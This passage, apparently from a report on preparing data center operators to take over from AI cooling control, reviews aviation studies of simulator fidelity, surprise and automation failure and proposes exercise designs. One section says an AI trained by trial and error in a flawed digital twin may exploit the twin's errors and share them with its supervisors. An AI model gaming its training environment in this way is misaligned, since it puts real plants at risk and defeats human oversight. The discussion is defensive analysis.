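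Each extra hour in a simulator tends to save less real practice than the one before. *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, by Povenmire and Roscoe, compared the flight hours saved by groups of student pilots who had spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a trainer. In the example above, five more simulator hours might cut the real practice from 7 hours to 6. The ratio of practice hours saved to simulator hours would be 0.4 for all ten hours but only 0.2 for the last five. Those five hours are still worthwhile if a simulator hour costs less than a fifth as much as an hour on the equipment. In a data center they probably would be, since real practice disturbs a plant that serves customers.

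Nobody can measure *Y*c for most takeover skills, because no company will let trainees spend ten hours practicing chiller failures on its real plant. Researchers who study emergencies usually put a trained and an untrained group through the same emergency once and compare the results. When even that is too dangerous, they train people on one simulated system and test them on another. This is called a quasi-transfer test, and its results are only as reliable as the simulation used for the test.

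### Physical and functional fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment. Functional fidelity is how correctly it responds to what the trainee does. A detailed virtual-reality pump with the wrong flow curve has only physical fidelity, while a plain diagram driven by the right equations has only functional fidelity.

Functional fidelity matters more than physical fidelity for plant control, because operators mostly work from numbers on a screen. They need to learn how long the water takes to warm, which commands an interlock will block and what the controller does next. Physical fidelity matters when the work depends on hands or senses, such as closing a generator breaker by hand while watching the phase instrument, or hearing that a pump has started to draw in air.

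The operators' screen is the easiest part of a data center to copy. A training simulator can therefore look exactly like the control room even if the model behind it is badly wrong, and trainees will have no way to tell.

### Aerodynamic stalls

Airlines had this problem with stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, causing the airflow to separate from the wing and lift to drop. The aircraft may then roll and respond poorly to its controls. The pilot has to push the nose down, even though the aircraft is already losing height.

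In 2009, the crews of Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447 did not recover from stalls, and the two crashes killed 278 people, according to University of Toronto Engineering. Peter Grant, who led the university's research on stall training, points out that the autopilot flies most of a commercial flight and may hand over to the pilots under the worst possible circumstances.

Older flight simulators prepared pilots poorly for full stalls, because their makers had validated them mainly up to the stall warning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to teach recovery from full stalls by March 2019. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines could use simulators that did not meet the new requirements only to teach the approach to a stall, and aircraft manufacturers often lacked the data to improve them.

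Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, tested for the FAA how much a better model would help. They used a Boeing 737 simulator with several models of the aircraft's behavior in a stall:

- the standard model, which had little roll in a stall
- the standard model with random roll added
- a "representative" model, based on wind-tunnel data, calculations and the opinion of a test pilot
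- a "specific" model, which Boeing built from hundreds of stalls in flight tests

Nine test pilots first flew all four models without knowing which was which. They disagreed about whether a model could train people effectively, giving ratings as far apart as 1 and 6 on a seven-point scale for the same model and task. They disagreed most about roll. One said the real aircraft never rolled more than 10 to 15 degrees in a stall, while another had seen it roll 90 degrees at high altitude. Each pilot may well have been right about the stalls he had flown. Experienced chiller technicians would have the same difficulty judging a simulated failure, because they have seen only a few real ones.

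Next, 45 airline pilots trained in three groups of 15, one each on the standard, representative and specific models. Schroeder and colleagues then tested all of them on the specific model, which was the closest to the real aircraft. They measured recovery time, further stalls, the order of control inputs and an instructor's rating. Each group's average rating was in the best category. The training model did affect recovery time in low-altitude stalls, where the means of the representative and specific groups differed by 2.8 seconds.

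Schroeder and colleagues concluded that any of the models would probably provide some valuable training if instructors knew its deficiencies. They thought a weaker pilot might benefit more from a realistic model than the average pilot did.

The pilots did much worse when they didn't expect the stall. During what they thought was a familiarization flight, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. All 45 had heard a briefing on the recovery procedure, but only 10 followed it completely, and only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot kept telling himself to get the nose down but didn't. So a good score in an announced exercise is weak evidence of how someone will handle an unexpected failure.

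Grant's team in Toronto ran a smaller experiment with 15 volunteers from Canadian airlines. Five trained on a representative stall model, five on a more severe one and five on a milder one. All 15 were then tested on the representative model. The team found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and Grant concluded that a representative model was good enough for training.

With five pilots in each group, the data don't support so strong a conclusion. By the usual statistical standards, a comparison of two groups of five is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, about two standard deviations. The experiment could have missed a smaller but important effect of the training models. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged the same problem for one of their own comparisons.

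Both teams also tested the pilots in a simulator. Their results suggest that practice with one stall model carries over to another, but they can't show that it carries over to an aircraft.

### Tests in a real aircraft

In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, an FAA-funded study, Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) taught student pilots to recover from upsets, in which an aircraft is suddenly at a dangerous angle. The students spent ten hours in a classroom and ten hours using Microsoft Flight Simulator on a desktop computer. A safety pilot then put a real aircraft into four different upsets while the student's eyes were closed. The main measure was how much altitude the student lost before flying straight and level again.

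In the first round, 28 trained pilots did better than 30 untrained ones on several measures, such as how hard they pulled out of a dive, but not on altitude lost. Rogers and colleagues blamed this partly on their own instruction. For example, they had taught students to level the wings before pulling out of a dive, when doing both together would have saved altitude. They corrected the course and ran a second round in an aerobatic aircraft, with 25 trained and 26 untrained pilots. The trained pilots then lost less altitude on average in all four upsets, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

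Leland, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, then added a group of 25 who spent part of their simulator time in a centrifuge that reproduced the forces of an upset and had a cockpit modeled on the test aircraft's. The table gives average altitude losses in feet for the second round and the centrifuge group. The last column gives the best recovery the researchers saw while training the safety pilots.

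| Upset | Untrained | Desktop simulator | Centrifuge | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 | 565 | 600 | 220 |
| Nose low, inverted | 1,069 | 949 | 885 | 350 |
| Nose high, upright | 340 | 331 | 213 | Gained 50 |
| Nose high, inverted | 465 | 382 | 368 | Gained 30 |

In the first upset, desktop training closed about a third of the gap between the untrained pilots and the best recovery, which is a demanding standard. In the third, it closed about 2%. Rogers and colleagues concluded that simulator training could prepare pilots for aerobatic flying in a real aircraft but could not replace it.

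These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of the training. The trained pilots had more flying experience, averaging 201 hours against 161 for the untrained pilots. The averages leave out the recoveries that the safety pilot had to finish, six for trained pilots and eight for untrained ones. The pilots also knew that an upset was coming, though not which one.

The centrifuge made little difference overall. Leland and colleagues had expected it to help, and some of them worked for its manufacturer, so they had no obvious reason to understate its benefits. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because motion sickness cut the average time in the centrifuge from the planned five hours to about two and a half, and some pilots waited up to four weeks for their flight test. The result is still a reason not to pay for physical realism before the model's responses are right.

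The desktop software's inaccuracy near a stall may explain the weak results in the nose-high upsets, where recoveries took the aircraft close to one. After one kind of stall, a pilot in the real aircraft needed only to relax the pull on the stick slightly, but in the software the pilot had to push until the aircraft was weightless for a second or two. Rogers and colleagues saw a significant risk of negative training in this mismatch. The significant savings in altitude came in the nose-low upsets, where the software was reasonably accurate. But nose-high recoveries also require control movements that ordinary pilots never use, so the software may not be the whole explanation.

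### Practicing past an alarm

Trainees might learn a bad habit even in an accurate simulator if the exercise rewards it. To practice a stall recovery, a pilot usually has to fly through several warnings that should prompt action in normal flying. Schroeder and colleagues switched off the stall warning during the approach to each training stall so that pilots wouldn't practice ignoring it.

Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this worry with two groups of 20 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* One group slowed the aircraft themselves and flew past the early warnings before recovering. The other group started from a paused simulation with a stall already developing and had to act as soon as it resumed. Both groups then faced an unexpected stall in the same simulator. The researchers measured reaction time, control movements,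 stress and the feeling of time pressure, then tested how well the pilots recognized stalls.

Pilots who had flown past the warnings and watched stalls develop reacted no more slowly than the other group, averaging 2.36 seconds against 2.49. They may have become better at recognizing a stall, since four pilots in the other group, but none in theirs, mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for one. But the pilots who had flown past the warnings felt more time pressure in the unexpected stall, and there were signs that they pushed the nose down less firmly.

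Landman and colleagues call the study exploratory because they compared many measures without correcting for false positives. They recommend using both kinds of exercise, which seems sensible for data centers too. In one session, a crew could learn the signs of pump failure by watching a pump fail gradually, and in another they could take over a plant that is already overheating. In the pump session, the instructor should make clear which alarm the crew would normally have acted on.

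### Why a good fit to normal operation isn't enough

A twin calibrated on normal operation, such as DCVerse, is unproven during a failure, just as a flight simulator validated only up to the stall warning is unproven in a stall. Better agreement with data doesn't guarantee better behavior in a recovery, either. In *Evaluating Flow Separation Model Fidelity for Stall in Piloted Flight Simulation*, Vaznelytė (2026) had a test pilot compare two stall models of a business jet. The more detailed type had fitted flight-test data about 30% better in earlier work. In the simulator it reproduced the start of a stall better, but it often oscillated more during the recovery. The reason is unclear, because only one pilot took part and the models also differed in other ways. Still, the study shows the value of having someone operate a model through a failure, because a person's corrections can reveal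 faults that a comparison with recorded data misses.

A twin that was accurate when the site opened can also grow less accurate as the plant changes, which engineers call model drift. OPAL-RT gives the example of a hall that runs hotter than it did in tests six months earlier, at the same rack density. Comparing current measurements with the original ones can help staff tell a blocked filter from a bad sensor or a change in airflow. If they just recalibrate the twin until its temperatures match, they may hide the cause. For example, a twin that represents a blocked filter as a weaker fan could match today's temperatures but respond wrongly when the fans speed up in an emergency.

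A digital twin has to rely on assumptions where it receives no measurements. If a valve has no position sensor, the twin may show it in the last commanded position, so the valve could appear open when it has actually stuck half closed. A failure can also cut power to the sensors or the network that carries their readings, so the twin loses measurements just when it most needs correcting.

Changes to control logic may be the most dangerous, because they sometimes have no effect until something fails. Suppose a plant's water warms by 0.7 K a minute without cooling and the servers can tolerate a rise of 6 K. In the twin, the chillers restart after five minutes, so the water warms by 3.5 K and the crew learns that it can safely wait. Then a technician changes the restart settings, and the real chillers need 12 minutes. Daily measurements would not reveal the change, but in a failure the water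 would pass the limit in less than nine minutes. A crew trained on the old model would probably wait too long before asking for a cut in the computing load, which is negative transfer.

OPAL-RT recommends recalibrating a twin after equipment swaps or changes to the sequence of operations, naming someone to maintain the model files, and repeating the affected test whenever a chiller rule or UPS firmware changes. OPAL-RT sells simulators, but its advice takes little effort to follow, and a training simulator with nobody assigned to maintain it will probably be out of date within a few months.

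### One model for the AI and its supervisors

Under NVIDIA's plans, as Talib describes them, developers could train AI agents in the same twin that staff use to rehearse failures. Both the AI and its supervisors could then learn the wrong response from an error in the twin.

In the chiller example, an AI trained in the outdated twin might learn to run the water 2 K warmer to save energy. That leaves a margin of 4 K, enough for a five-minute restart. The supervisors see no reason to object, because the water stayed within its limit when they practiced the same restart in the same twin. But the real restart takes 12 minutes, and the water reaches its limit in less than six minutes.

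A supervisor is most useful when their mistakes are independent of the AI's. Suppose the AI and the supervisor would each mishandle one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will mishandle the same fault 1% of the time. If half of each one's mistakes come from the same errors in the twin, that rises to slightly more than 5%. The supervisor still mishandles one fault in ten, but catches far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

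Training an AI by trial and error may make this worse. The software searches for settings that score well in the twin, and some score well only because the twin overestimates their performance. It may therefore steer the real plant toward conditions that the twin simulates inaccurately, including some that the BMS would rarely have reached.

There are good replies to this argument. Supervisors also learn from manuals, colleagues and maintenance work, so errors in the twin won't necessarily mislead them. Interlocks and sensible limits in the BMS work independently of the twin. A second model might not be independent of the first, since engineers might build both from the same drawings and manufacturers' curves. One well-maintained twin could easily be safer than two neglected ones. Talib expects operators to spend more of their time keeping the model accurate, and people who correct a model's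 errors learn where not to trust it.

I think the risk exists, but nobody appears to have measured how large it is. The practical answer is to keep the shared twin and train people on cases where it might be wrong. An instructor could vary the restart time, pump strength and heat capacity between exercises, as Schroeder's team randomized the roll in some of its stall models. Trainees would then have to check how the plant was responding instead of relying on a remembered number. The company could also keep a few real incidents out of the AI's training and use them to test both the AI and its supervisors.

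### Testing a twin against real failures

The best opportunity to test whether simulator practice carries over is during commissioning, when engineers test the installed plant one component at a time and then all together. OPAL-RT says the final tests can include a utility failure, a loss of chilled water and an emergency shutdown. Electric heaters usually stand in for the servers, so a mistake doesn't affect customers.

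These tests can check the twin's predictions of the order of events, how long each machine takes to restart and how fast the water warms. They also reveal faults that no model would have predicted, such as swapped sensor connections and slow valve motors. Engineers should calibrate the twin with one test and hold back another to check how well it predicts the results.

Commissioning tests also have limits. They are run on a new, clean plant, using heaters that don't throttle or speed up their fans as servers do. OPAL-RT warns that a cooling system can pass at partial load and still let a hot aisle overheat at full density. The tests also cover only one day, so they are a poor guide to a plant that has since been modified.

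Planned tests on the working plant can keep the evidence current. A generator test shows how long the generator takes to start and whether it accepts the load. It doesn't show whether an operator could connect the generator by hand, unless the controls happen to fail during the test. Staff can also test cooling within safe limits. In the takeover exercise's invented plant, they could stop chiller 2 and let chiller 1 carry as much of the 3 MW load as it can. The twin predicts that the water will warm by 3 K during the 25 minutes before chiller 2 can restart.

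If the loop warms by 4 K instead, it may hold a quarter less heat per degree than the twin assumes, or chiller 1 may be removing 2.33 MW instead of 2.5 MW. Both explanations fit the test, but they predict different warming after a complete loss of cooling. The loop would warm by 6 K in about six minutes if its heat capacity is smaller, but would still take eight if the chiller is weaker. Staff could find out which explanation is right by measuring chiller 1's output from its flow and temperatures. They still would not know how the chillers restart with very hot water, and testing this on the real plant could cause an outage.

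Recorded incidents are the only evidence about failures that nobody would cause on purpose. Engineers set the twin to the conditions just before the incident, feed in the recorded weather and computing load, and compare its temperatures with the recorded ones. This tests only the twin's physics if they also feed in every recorded valve and pump command. Letting the simulated controls choose the commands is a harder and more useful test that also covers the control logic.

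Replaying an incident requires frequent readings, and even then the log may omit a valve that somebody opened by hand. More fundamentally, the record covers only what happened after the actions people took. A trainee will act differently, and nobody can confirm from the record how the plant would have responded. Several incidents that operators handled differently would give more confidence than one, but few sites have them.

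All of these checks test the model, not whether people trained on it perform better in a real plant. No published experiment appears to have tested that with data center staff. The flight experiments make some benefit likely, but their numbers can't be applied to operators who watch a screen and have minutes to respond. A company that quotes a figure for how well its training transfers should therefore be able to say who was tested, on what equipment and against which comparison group.

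Such an experiment looks feasible during commissioning, while heaters are still producing the load. Half of a new site's operators could train on the simulator while the other half spent the same time in a classroom. Each crew would then face an unannounced chiller failure, with an engineer ready to step in, and researchers would record how soon the crew found the cause and how warm the water became. The main obstacle is finding enough operators. Even if each operator took the test alone, detecting a fairly large difference of 0.8 standard deviations would take about 26 people in each group, so several sites would probably have to run the same test and pool their results.

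## Preparing people for failures they do not expect

A crew that arrives for a chiller-failure exercise already knows that a chiller will fail. In a real failure, the crew has to work out what has gone wrong, which can be the hardest part of taking over from automatic control.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested how much this matters in a 2013 experiment with the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, through three emergencies in a simulator: a stall, an engine failure on takeoff, and wind shear near the ground, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift.

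Casner's team tested how 18 pilots responded to emergencies. All of them responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form that airlines use for training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they hadn't practiced, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The team also found that pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected versions. Their responses to these versions varied more, and some pilots couldn't tell what kind of event they were facing, according to Kinney's *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events* (2018).

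A predictable drill can produce this pattern because it tests only half of the skill. The chance that a crew handles a failure is roughly

P(success) = P(recognize) × P(respond correctly, once recognized)

An announced drill sets the probability of recognizing the failure to 1. Suppose a crew responds correctly in 95% of announced drills but would recognize the failure only half the time on a normal shift. It would then handle about 48% of real failures correctly. Perfecting the response would add only 2.5 percentage points, while raising recognition from 50% to 70% would add 19. The crew could not learn this from its drill scores, which are already close to perfect.

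Kinney criticizes parts of Casner's method. The experimenter told the pilots that he wasn't assessing their personal skills, which may have made them try less hard, and the other pilot in the cockpit acted only on request. But those conditions presumably applied to the familiar emergencies too, so they don't easily explain why the same pilots did worse on the unfamiliar ones.

A more serious gap is that Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by giving 20 pilots the same stall twice. In one version, the pilots knew that the aircraft would stall when it crossed a landmark. In the other, they thought the session had moved on to sensory illusions, and the stall began while they were rating how sick they felt. Half the pilots had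 the surprise stall first.

All 20 pilots had practiced four stall recoveries shortly before, yet they had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. Questionnaires and body sensors confirmed that they were surprised. In the FAA's test of stall models, most pilots mishandled a surprise stall, but none flew the same stall with a warning for comparison.

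### Surprise and startle

Startle and surprise can both slow a person down in an emergency. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) defines startle as a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. It can occur without any noise, for example when something expected fails to happen.

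Startle and surprise also differ in how long they last. Diarra and colleagues report that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and impairs thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person has worked out a new explanation, which may take longer than the time available to respond.

A breaker that opens with a bang may startle an operator. The faulty-sensor exercise described earlier, in which an optimizer quietly stops a chiller, would surprise the crew without startling them. Such failures are probably the main concern in a control room. If an operator has 15 minutes to respond, losing one minute to being startled still leaves enough time, but spending ten minutes believing the wrong explanation may not.

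Kinney's experiments also suggest that keeping calm isn't enough to handle an unexpected failure. Kinney tracked the heart rate, pupils and eye movements of students and general aviation pilots during expected and unexpected failures in a simulator. In an unexpected engine failure, the pilots' attention narrowed to a few instruments. In an unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested they hadn't recognized the stall. They performed worse in the unexpected events, but the people who did badly were not the most aroused. Performance didn't differ significantly between students, intermediate pilots and commercial pilots.

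Diarra and colleagues report figures from a study of 22 pilots by Kinney and the psychologist David O'Hare. No pilots crashed after an expected engine failure, but 45.5% crashed or tried to land on water after an unexpected one. The pilots' heart rates rose by an average of only nine beats a minute.

### Unpredictable practice

If predictable drills don't give trainees practice in recognizing a failure, the obvious remedy is to make the drills less predictable. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organization TNO tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in all, in which either an engine or the rudder failed.

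Ten of the pilots learned beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated similar runs in blocks. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For this second group, the researchers alternated the failures, changed their timing and the wind, and explained each failure only after the pilot had experienced it once. These pilots generally took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor might have thought they were learning less.

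The main test combined the two failures at a new airport. One engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practiced managing each failure separately, but not landing with both. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls couldn't counter the engines' uneven thrust, so a pilot who added power to slow the descent could lose control.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the average throttle setting was 19% of maximum in the varied group and 56% in the predictable group. With only ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

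Both groups took a little over 20 seconds on average to call out the engine failure, but they differed in what they did next. The varied group also found the events easier to understand. Varied practice seems to have taught that group how thrust and speed affect control, which they could apply to a landing they had never been shown.

The researchers also included a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually drifted too low. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group took 136, not a significant difference. Half an hour of varied practice hadn't measurably improved general troubleshooting. By analogy, a crew that has practiced many kinds of pump failure may be no better prepared for a generator that won't connect.

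The test followed soon after the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. The researchers also moved a few pilots between groups to balance their experience, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Three pilots in the varied group briefly lost roll control during practice. That may have been a useful lesson in itself, but the result held when they were excluded.

Rehearsing every failure separately isn't a realistic alternative. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) argues that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for "if-then" checklists to cover. The same is true of a fairly small cooling plant. If 20 components can each fail in three ways, there are 60 single failures and 1,710 combinations of two components failing together. At one combination a month, a crew would need more than 140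 years to rehearse them all.

### An hour of training for startle

Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested a routine that pilots could use before they understood the problem. Gillen recruited 40 two-pilot crews from a US airline and trained about half of them with a briefing and an hour in the simulator. These crews learned to bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, and only then analyze what was wrong.

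Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. At low altitude, a crew already short of fuel received a landing gear warning during its approach and had to abandon the landing. At high altitude, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automatic flight system dropped out, much as on Air France 447. Jackman (2017), in *Training for Startle*, gives the scores on a five-point scale, on which 3 meets the FAA standard for airline pilots:

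| Scenario | Untrained crews | Trained crews |
|---|---|---|
| High altitude | 2.67 | 3.72 |
| Low altitude | 2.60 | 3.70 |

The differences are about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an hour of practice. The training improved how well crews handled the emergency, but it couldn't have changed whether they survived, because every crew eventually recovered.

The comparison doesn't show that the routine itself caused the improvement. The trained crews had also just spent an hour practicing one low-altitude and one high-altitude emergency, while the untrained crews had not. A fairer control group would have spent that hour on ordinary emergency drills. Gillen also notes that the pilots were volunteers and had just finished their regular training, so they may have been sharper than usual. Jackman reports that Gillen, speaking at an air safety conference, called for research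 into the effect over longer intervals.

A data center crew could use a similar routine, but it would have to start with checks. Level flight at moderate power is nearly always safe for an aircraft, but a data center has no pump speed or valve position that is safe for every cooling fault. For example, starting a second chiller can trip both chillers if there isn't enough flow. The crew might sensibly start by confirming that coolant is flowing and that the pumps and chillers have power. They would then estimate how many minutes remain and decide whether to ask for less computing before looking for the cause. Nobody appears to have tested such a routine in a data center.

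### Noticing that the automation is wrong

Gillen's crews knew at once that something was wrong because a warning sounded or the automatic system disengaged. An optimizer that misreads a sensor keeps running, so someone has to notice the error.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people choosing routes in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons by rules. After the system failed, the people who had relied on it most took longer to decide for themselves. They also understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone who watches software choose a setting can see the readings without working out what they imply, which they would have to do to choose the setting themselves.

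This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect operators who haven't lost any skill. Someone who controlled the plant by hand yesterday can be out of the loop today after several hours of watching.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see how the amount of automation affects people. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions.

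In a data center, that boundary falls between a tool that points out an unusual temperature and one that recommends or applies a new setpoint. Uptime Institute's survey of operators found far more support for the first kind than for software that controls equipment. A tool that recommends actions is past the boundary even if an operator must approve them. To keep operators thinking about the plant, such a tool could ask for their own choice before showing its recommendation. That would add effort to every decision, though, and Google's operators had already complained about the effort of applying recommendations.

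### Letting trainees see the automation fail

One way to prepare people for faulty automation is to let them experience it in training. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended responses but was occasionally wrong. The researchers counted how many of the relevant readings each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

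People generally checked the aid's advice too little, but those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more than those who hadn't. When the aid later gave false advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. Checking didn't guarantee a correct decision, and people who skipped it could still be right by luck, but instructors can observe and train this habit.

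In 2016, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues examined whether such experience carries over to other kinds of automation failure. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automatic fault repair. The automation always worked for one group. For a second group, it detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them, and for a third, it sometimes missed faults. A week later, all three groups faced both misdiagnoses and missed faults.

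The people who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the automation sometimes missed faults, but not that its diagnoses could be wrong. The differences in trust that the training had created also disappeared during the test. So one memorable failure in a simulator probably won't make an operator cautious about automation in general.

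The products that data centers are buying can fail in different ways. A cooling optimizer can do nothing while a pump wears out, or stop a chiller that the plant needs. An assistant that answers operators' questions can name the wrong cause of a problem and explain it convincingly. A crew that has practiced only with an optimizer that doesn't explain its actions may be badly prepared for the assistant.

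These experiments used laboratory tasks that participants learned within hours, so their figures can't be used to predict how professional operators would behave. An experienced technician knows more about pumps than a laboratory participant, which should make a bad diagnosis easier to catch. But the technician has also seen the software work correctly for far longer, which should make catching one harder.

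### Rules for data center exercises

The same alarm should have different causes in different exercises. Take the invented plant from the earlier takeover exercise, which has a 3 MW computing load, two chillers and an optimizer that normally keeps the supply water at 20°C. An alarm sounds when the water reaches 22°C. Any of these could be responsible:

| Hidden cause | Evidence | Best first response |
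|---|---|---|
| The return-water sensor reads 2 K low, so the optimizer has stopped chiller 2. | The calculated cooling load is below the metered power, and every supply thermometer reads 22°C. | Leave AI control and set the pump by hand |
| The supply-water sensor has jumped by 2 K, and the water is really at 20°C. | The calculated cooling load is below the metered power, but the chillers' own outlet thermometers read 20°C. | Switch the controls to a healthy sensor |
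| Chiller 2 has broken down. | The calculated load matches the power, but chiller 2 is showing a fault. | Ask for less computing, and leave the optimizer running |
| A large job has started while one chiller was running and the water was already at 21.5°C. | The calculated load matches the power, and chiller 2 is starting normally. | Watch, and act if the water is still warming once chiller 2 is cooling |

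The second row is a false alarm. The crew solved the original exercise by noticing that the calculated cooling load was lower than the metered power. The same mismatch appears here, because a supply reading that is 2 K too high shrinks the apparent temperature rise just as a low return reading does. A crew that has learned to leave AI control whenever it sees this mismatch would hand the plant to a BMS that uses the same bad sensor.

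In the last row, the water warms by about 0.6 K during the five minutes before chiller 2 starts to cool, and peaks near 22.1°C. The alarm is genuine, but the operator does not need to take over.

By changing a few settings, an instructor can combine four causes, three outdoor temperatures and two levels of computing load into 24 versions of one alarm. The Delft results suggest keeping such a set within one family of failures, so that trainees can learn the principle behind them, and building a separate set for electrical faults. Beginners may need a few predictable runs first. The Delft team left open when in training unpredictability should start.

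Each set should also vary how the automation fails. The optimizer could take a harmful action in one session and miss a fault in another, and an assistant could give the wrong diagnosis in a third. To show whether trainees check the advice they get, the simulator can record which readings they open before accepting it, as Bahner and colleagues did.

Some exercises should contain no failure. Suppose every exercise lasts an hour and includes one failure at a random time. After 50 quiet minutes, the trainee knows it must come in the next ten. If half the exercises contain no failure, the chance of one in those last ten minutes is one in seven. Trainees then have a reason to keep judging the plant on its readings instead of waiting for the instructor to trigger a failure.

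Exercises should begin during routine work, so that the first sign of a failure appears while the trainee is, for example, logging readings, handing over a shift or approving a maintenance job. To surprise their pilots, Landman, Groen and colleagues had to describe the session falsely and distract them with a question. An instructor can do much the same by scheduling a session on a new screen layout and simulating a pump failure halfway through, provided that trainees have agreed in general to unannounced failures. In other sessions, the trainee should arrive after the alarm and have only the screens and a short handover note, since an operator called from home will have little more.

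Finally, in some exercises, taking over from automatic control should be the wrong choice. Phaidra's software, for example, adjusts the coolant before the heat from a new job arrives. If an operator switches the software off because the coolant briefly exceeds its setpoint as a large job starts, the slower PID loop has to handle the surge. The coolant may then get much hotter than if the operator had waited.

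If exercises never include software that is working properly, training can reward people for taking over every time. Suppose crew A takes over from the AI in 9 out of 10 exercises in which the software is failing, but also in 8 out of 10 in which it is working properly. Crew B takes over in 8 out of 10 of the failing cases and 2 out of 10 of the working ones. An instructor who runs only failures will rate crew A higher. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 0.1 for crew A and 0.6 for crew B, which is a much better guide to how well each crew can tell failing software from working software.

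The gap matters more on shift, where most alarms have ordinary causes. If one alarm in 50 means that automatic control is failing, 1,000 alarms include 20 real failures. At those rates, crew A would take over correctly 18 times and needlessly 784 times, while crew B would take over correctly 16 times and needlessly 196 times. Most of crew B's takeovers would still be unnecessary, so its training should concentrate on reducing them without missing more real failures.

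### Months of quiet monitoring

A skeptic could accept all these rules and still say that they miss the main problem, which is that no afternoon exercise can make a trainee expect nothing to happen. A trainee in a simulator knows that somebody is watching and that something may fail, while an operator who has watched an optimizer work reliably for eight months expects an uneventful shift. Even if half the exercises are uneventful, the trainee sees a failure every second session, whereas the operator sees one in perhaps several hundred shifts.

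Researchers have the same difficulty in the laboratory. The test scenarios in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance During Simulated In-Flight Events* included more surprising events than startling ones because the researchers thought it would be hard to surprise enough of the pilots. Better automation will make the problem worse. Hancock and colleagues predict that unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves.

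The best reply is that exercises don't have to reproduce the boredom, because alarms can alert operators to many faults. In the faulty-sensor exercise, the alarm sounds at minute 17 whether or not the crew is paying attention. The site could also program the BMS to continuously compare the calculated cooling load with the metered power, which would detect the fault much earlier. After the alarm, the crew still has to find the cause and choose a response, and varied practice should help with both. In the Delft experiment, the two groups identified the engine failure equally fast, but one landed safely far more often.

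This reply is convincing for failures that set off an alarm. It is much less convincing for slow faults that no alarm covers, which an operator has to notice during a quiet shift. A month of good exercises may not change what operators pay attention to on a night shift. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) suggests that pilots' retention of the thinking skills needed for manual flight may depend on how actively they supervise the automation, so what operators do while monitoring may matter too.

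Operators could practice for those faults during their normal shifts. Airport security already does something similar, with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. In a data center, false readings on the live screens would be dangerous, because an operator might act on them or dismiss a real fault as a test. A separate screen could instead replay the previous day's readings, sometimes with a slow fault added, and the operator would say whether anything looks wrong. The exercise would take a few minutes and could happen at any hour.

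Such checks would also give a site evidence it can't get from the simulator. The site could compare how many inserted faults operators find before and after a course of exercises, and on quiet nights versus busy days. If operators still miss most of them after the course, the company would probably gain more from better alarms than from more simulator hours.

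## How quickly takeover skills fade and how often to practise

A crew that handles an unexpected chiller failure well in March may handle the same failure badly in December if it hasn't practised since. Skill decay, the loss of a learned skill without practice, determines how often a site has to repeat its exercises. The better the automation works, the longer operators go without practice. Most measurements of skill decay come from tasks much simpler than running a cooling plant, but they give a rough idea of how fast skills fade and which fade first.

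### Losses over time

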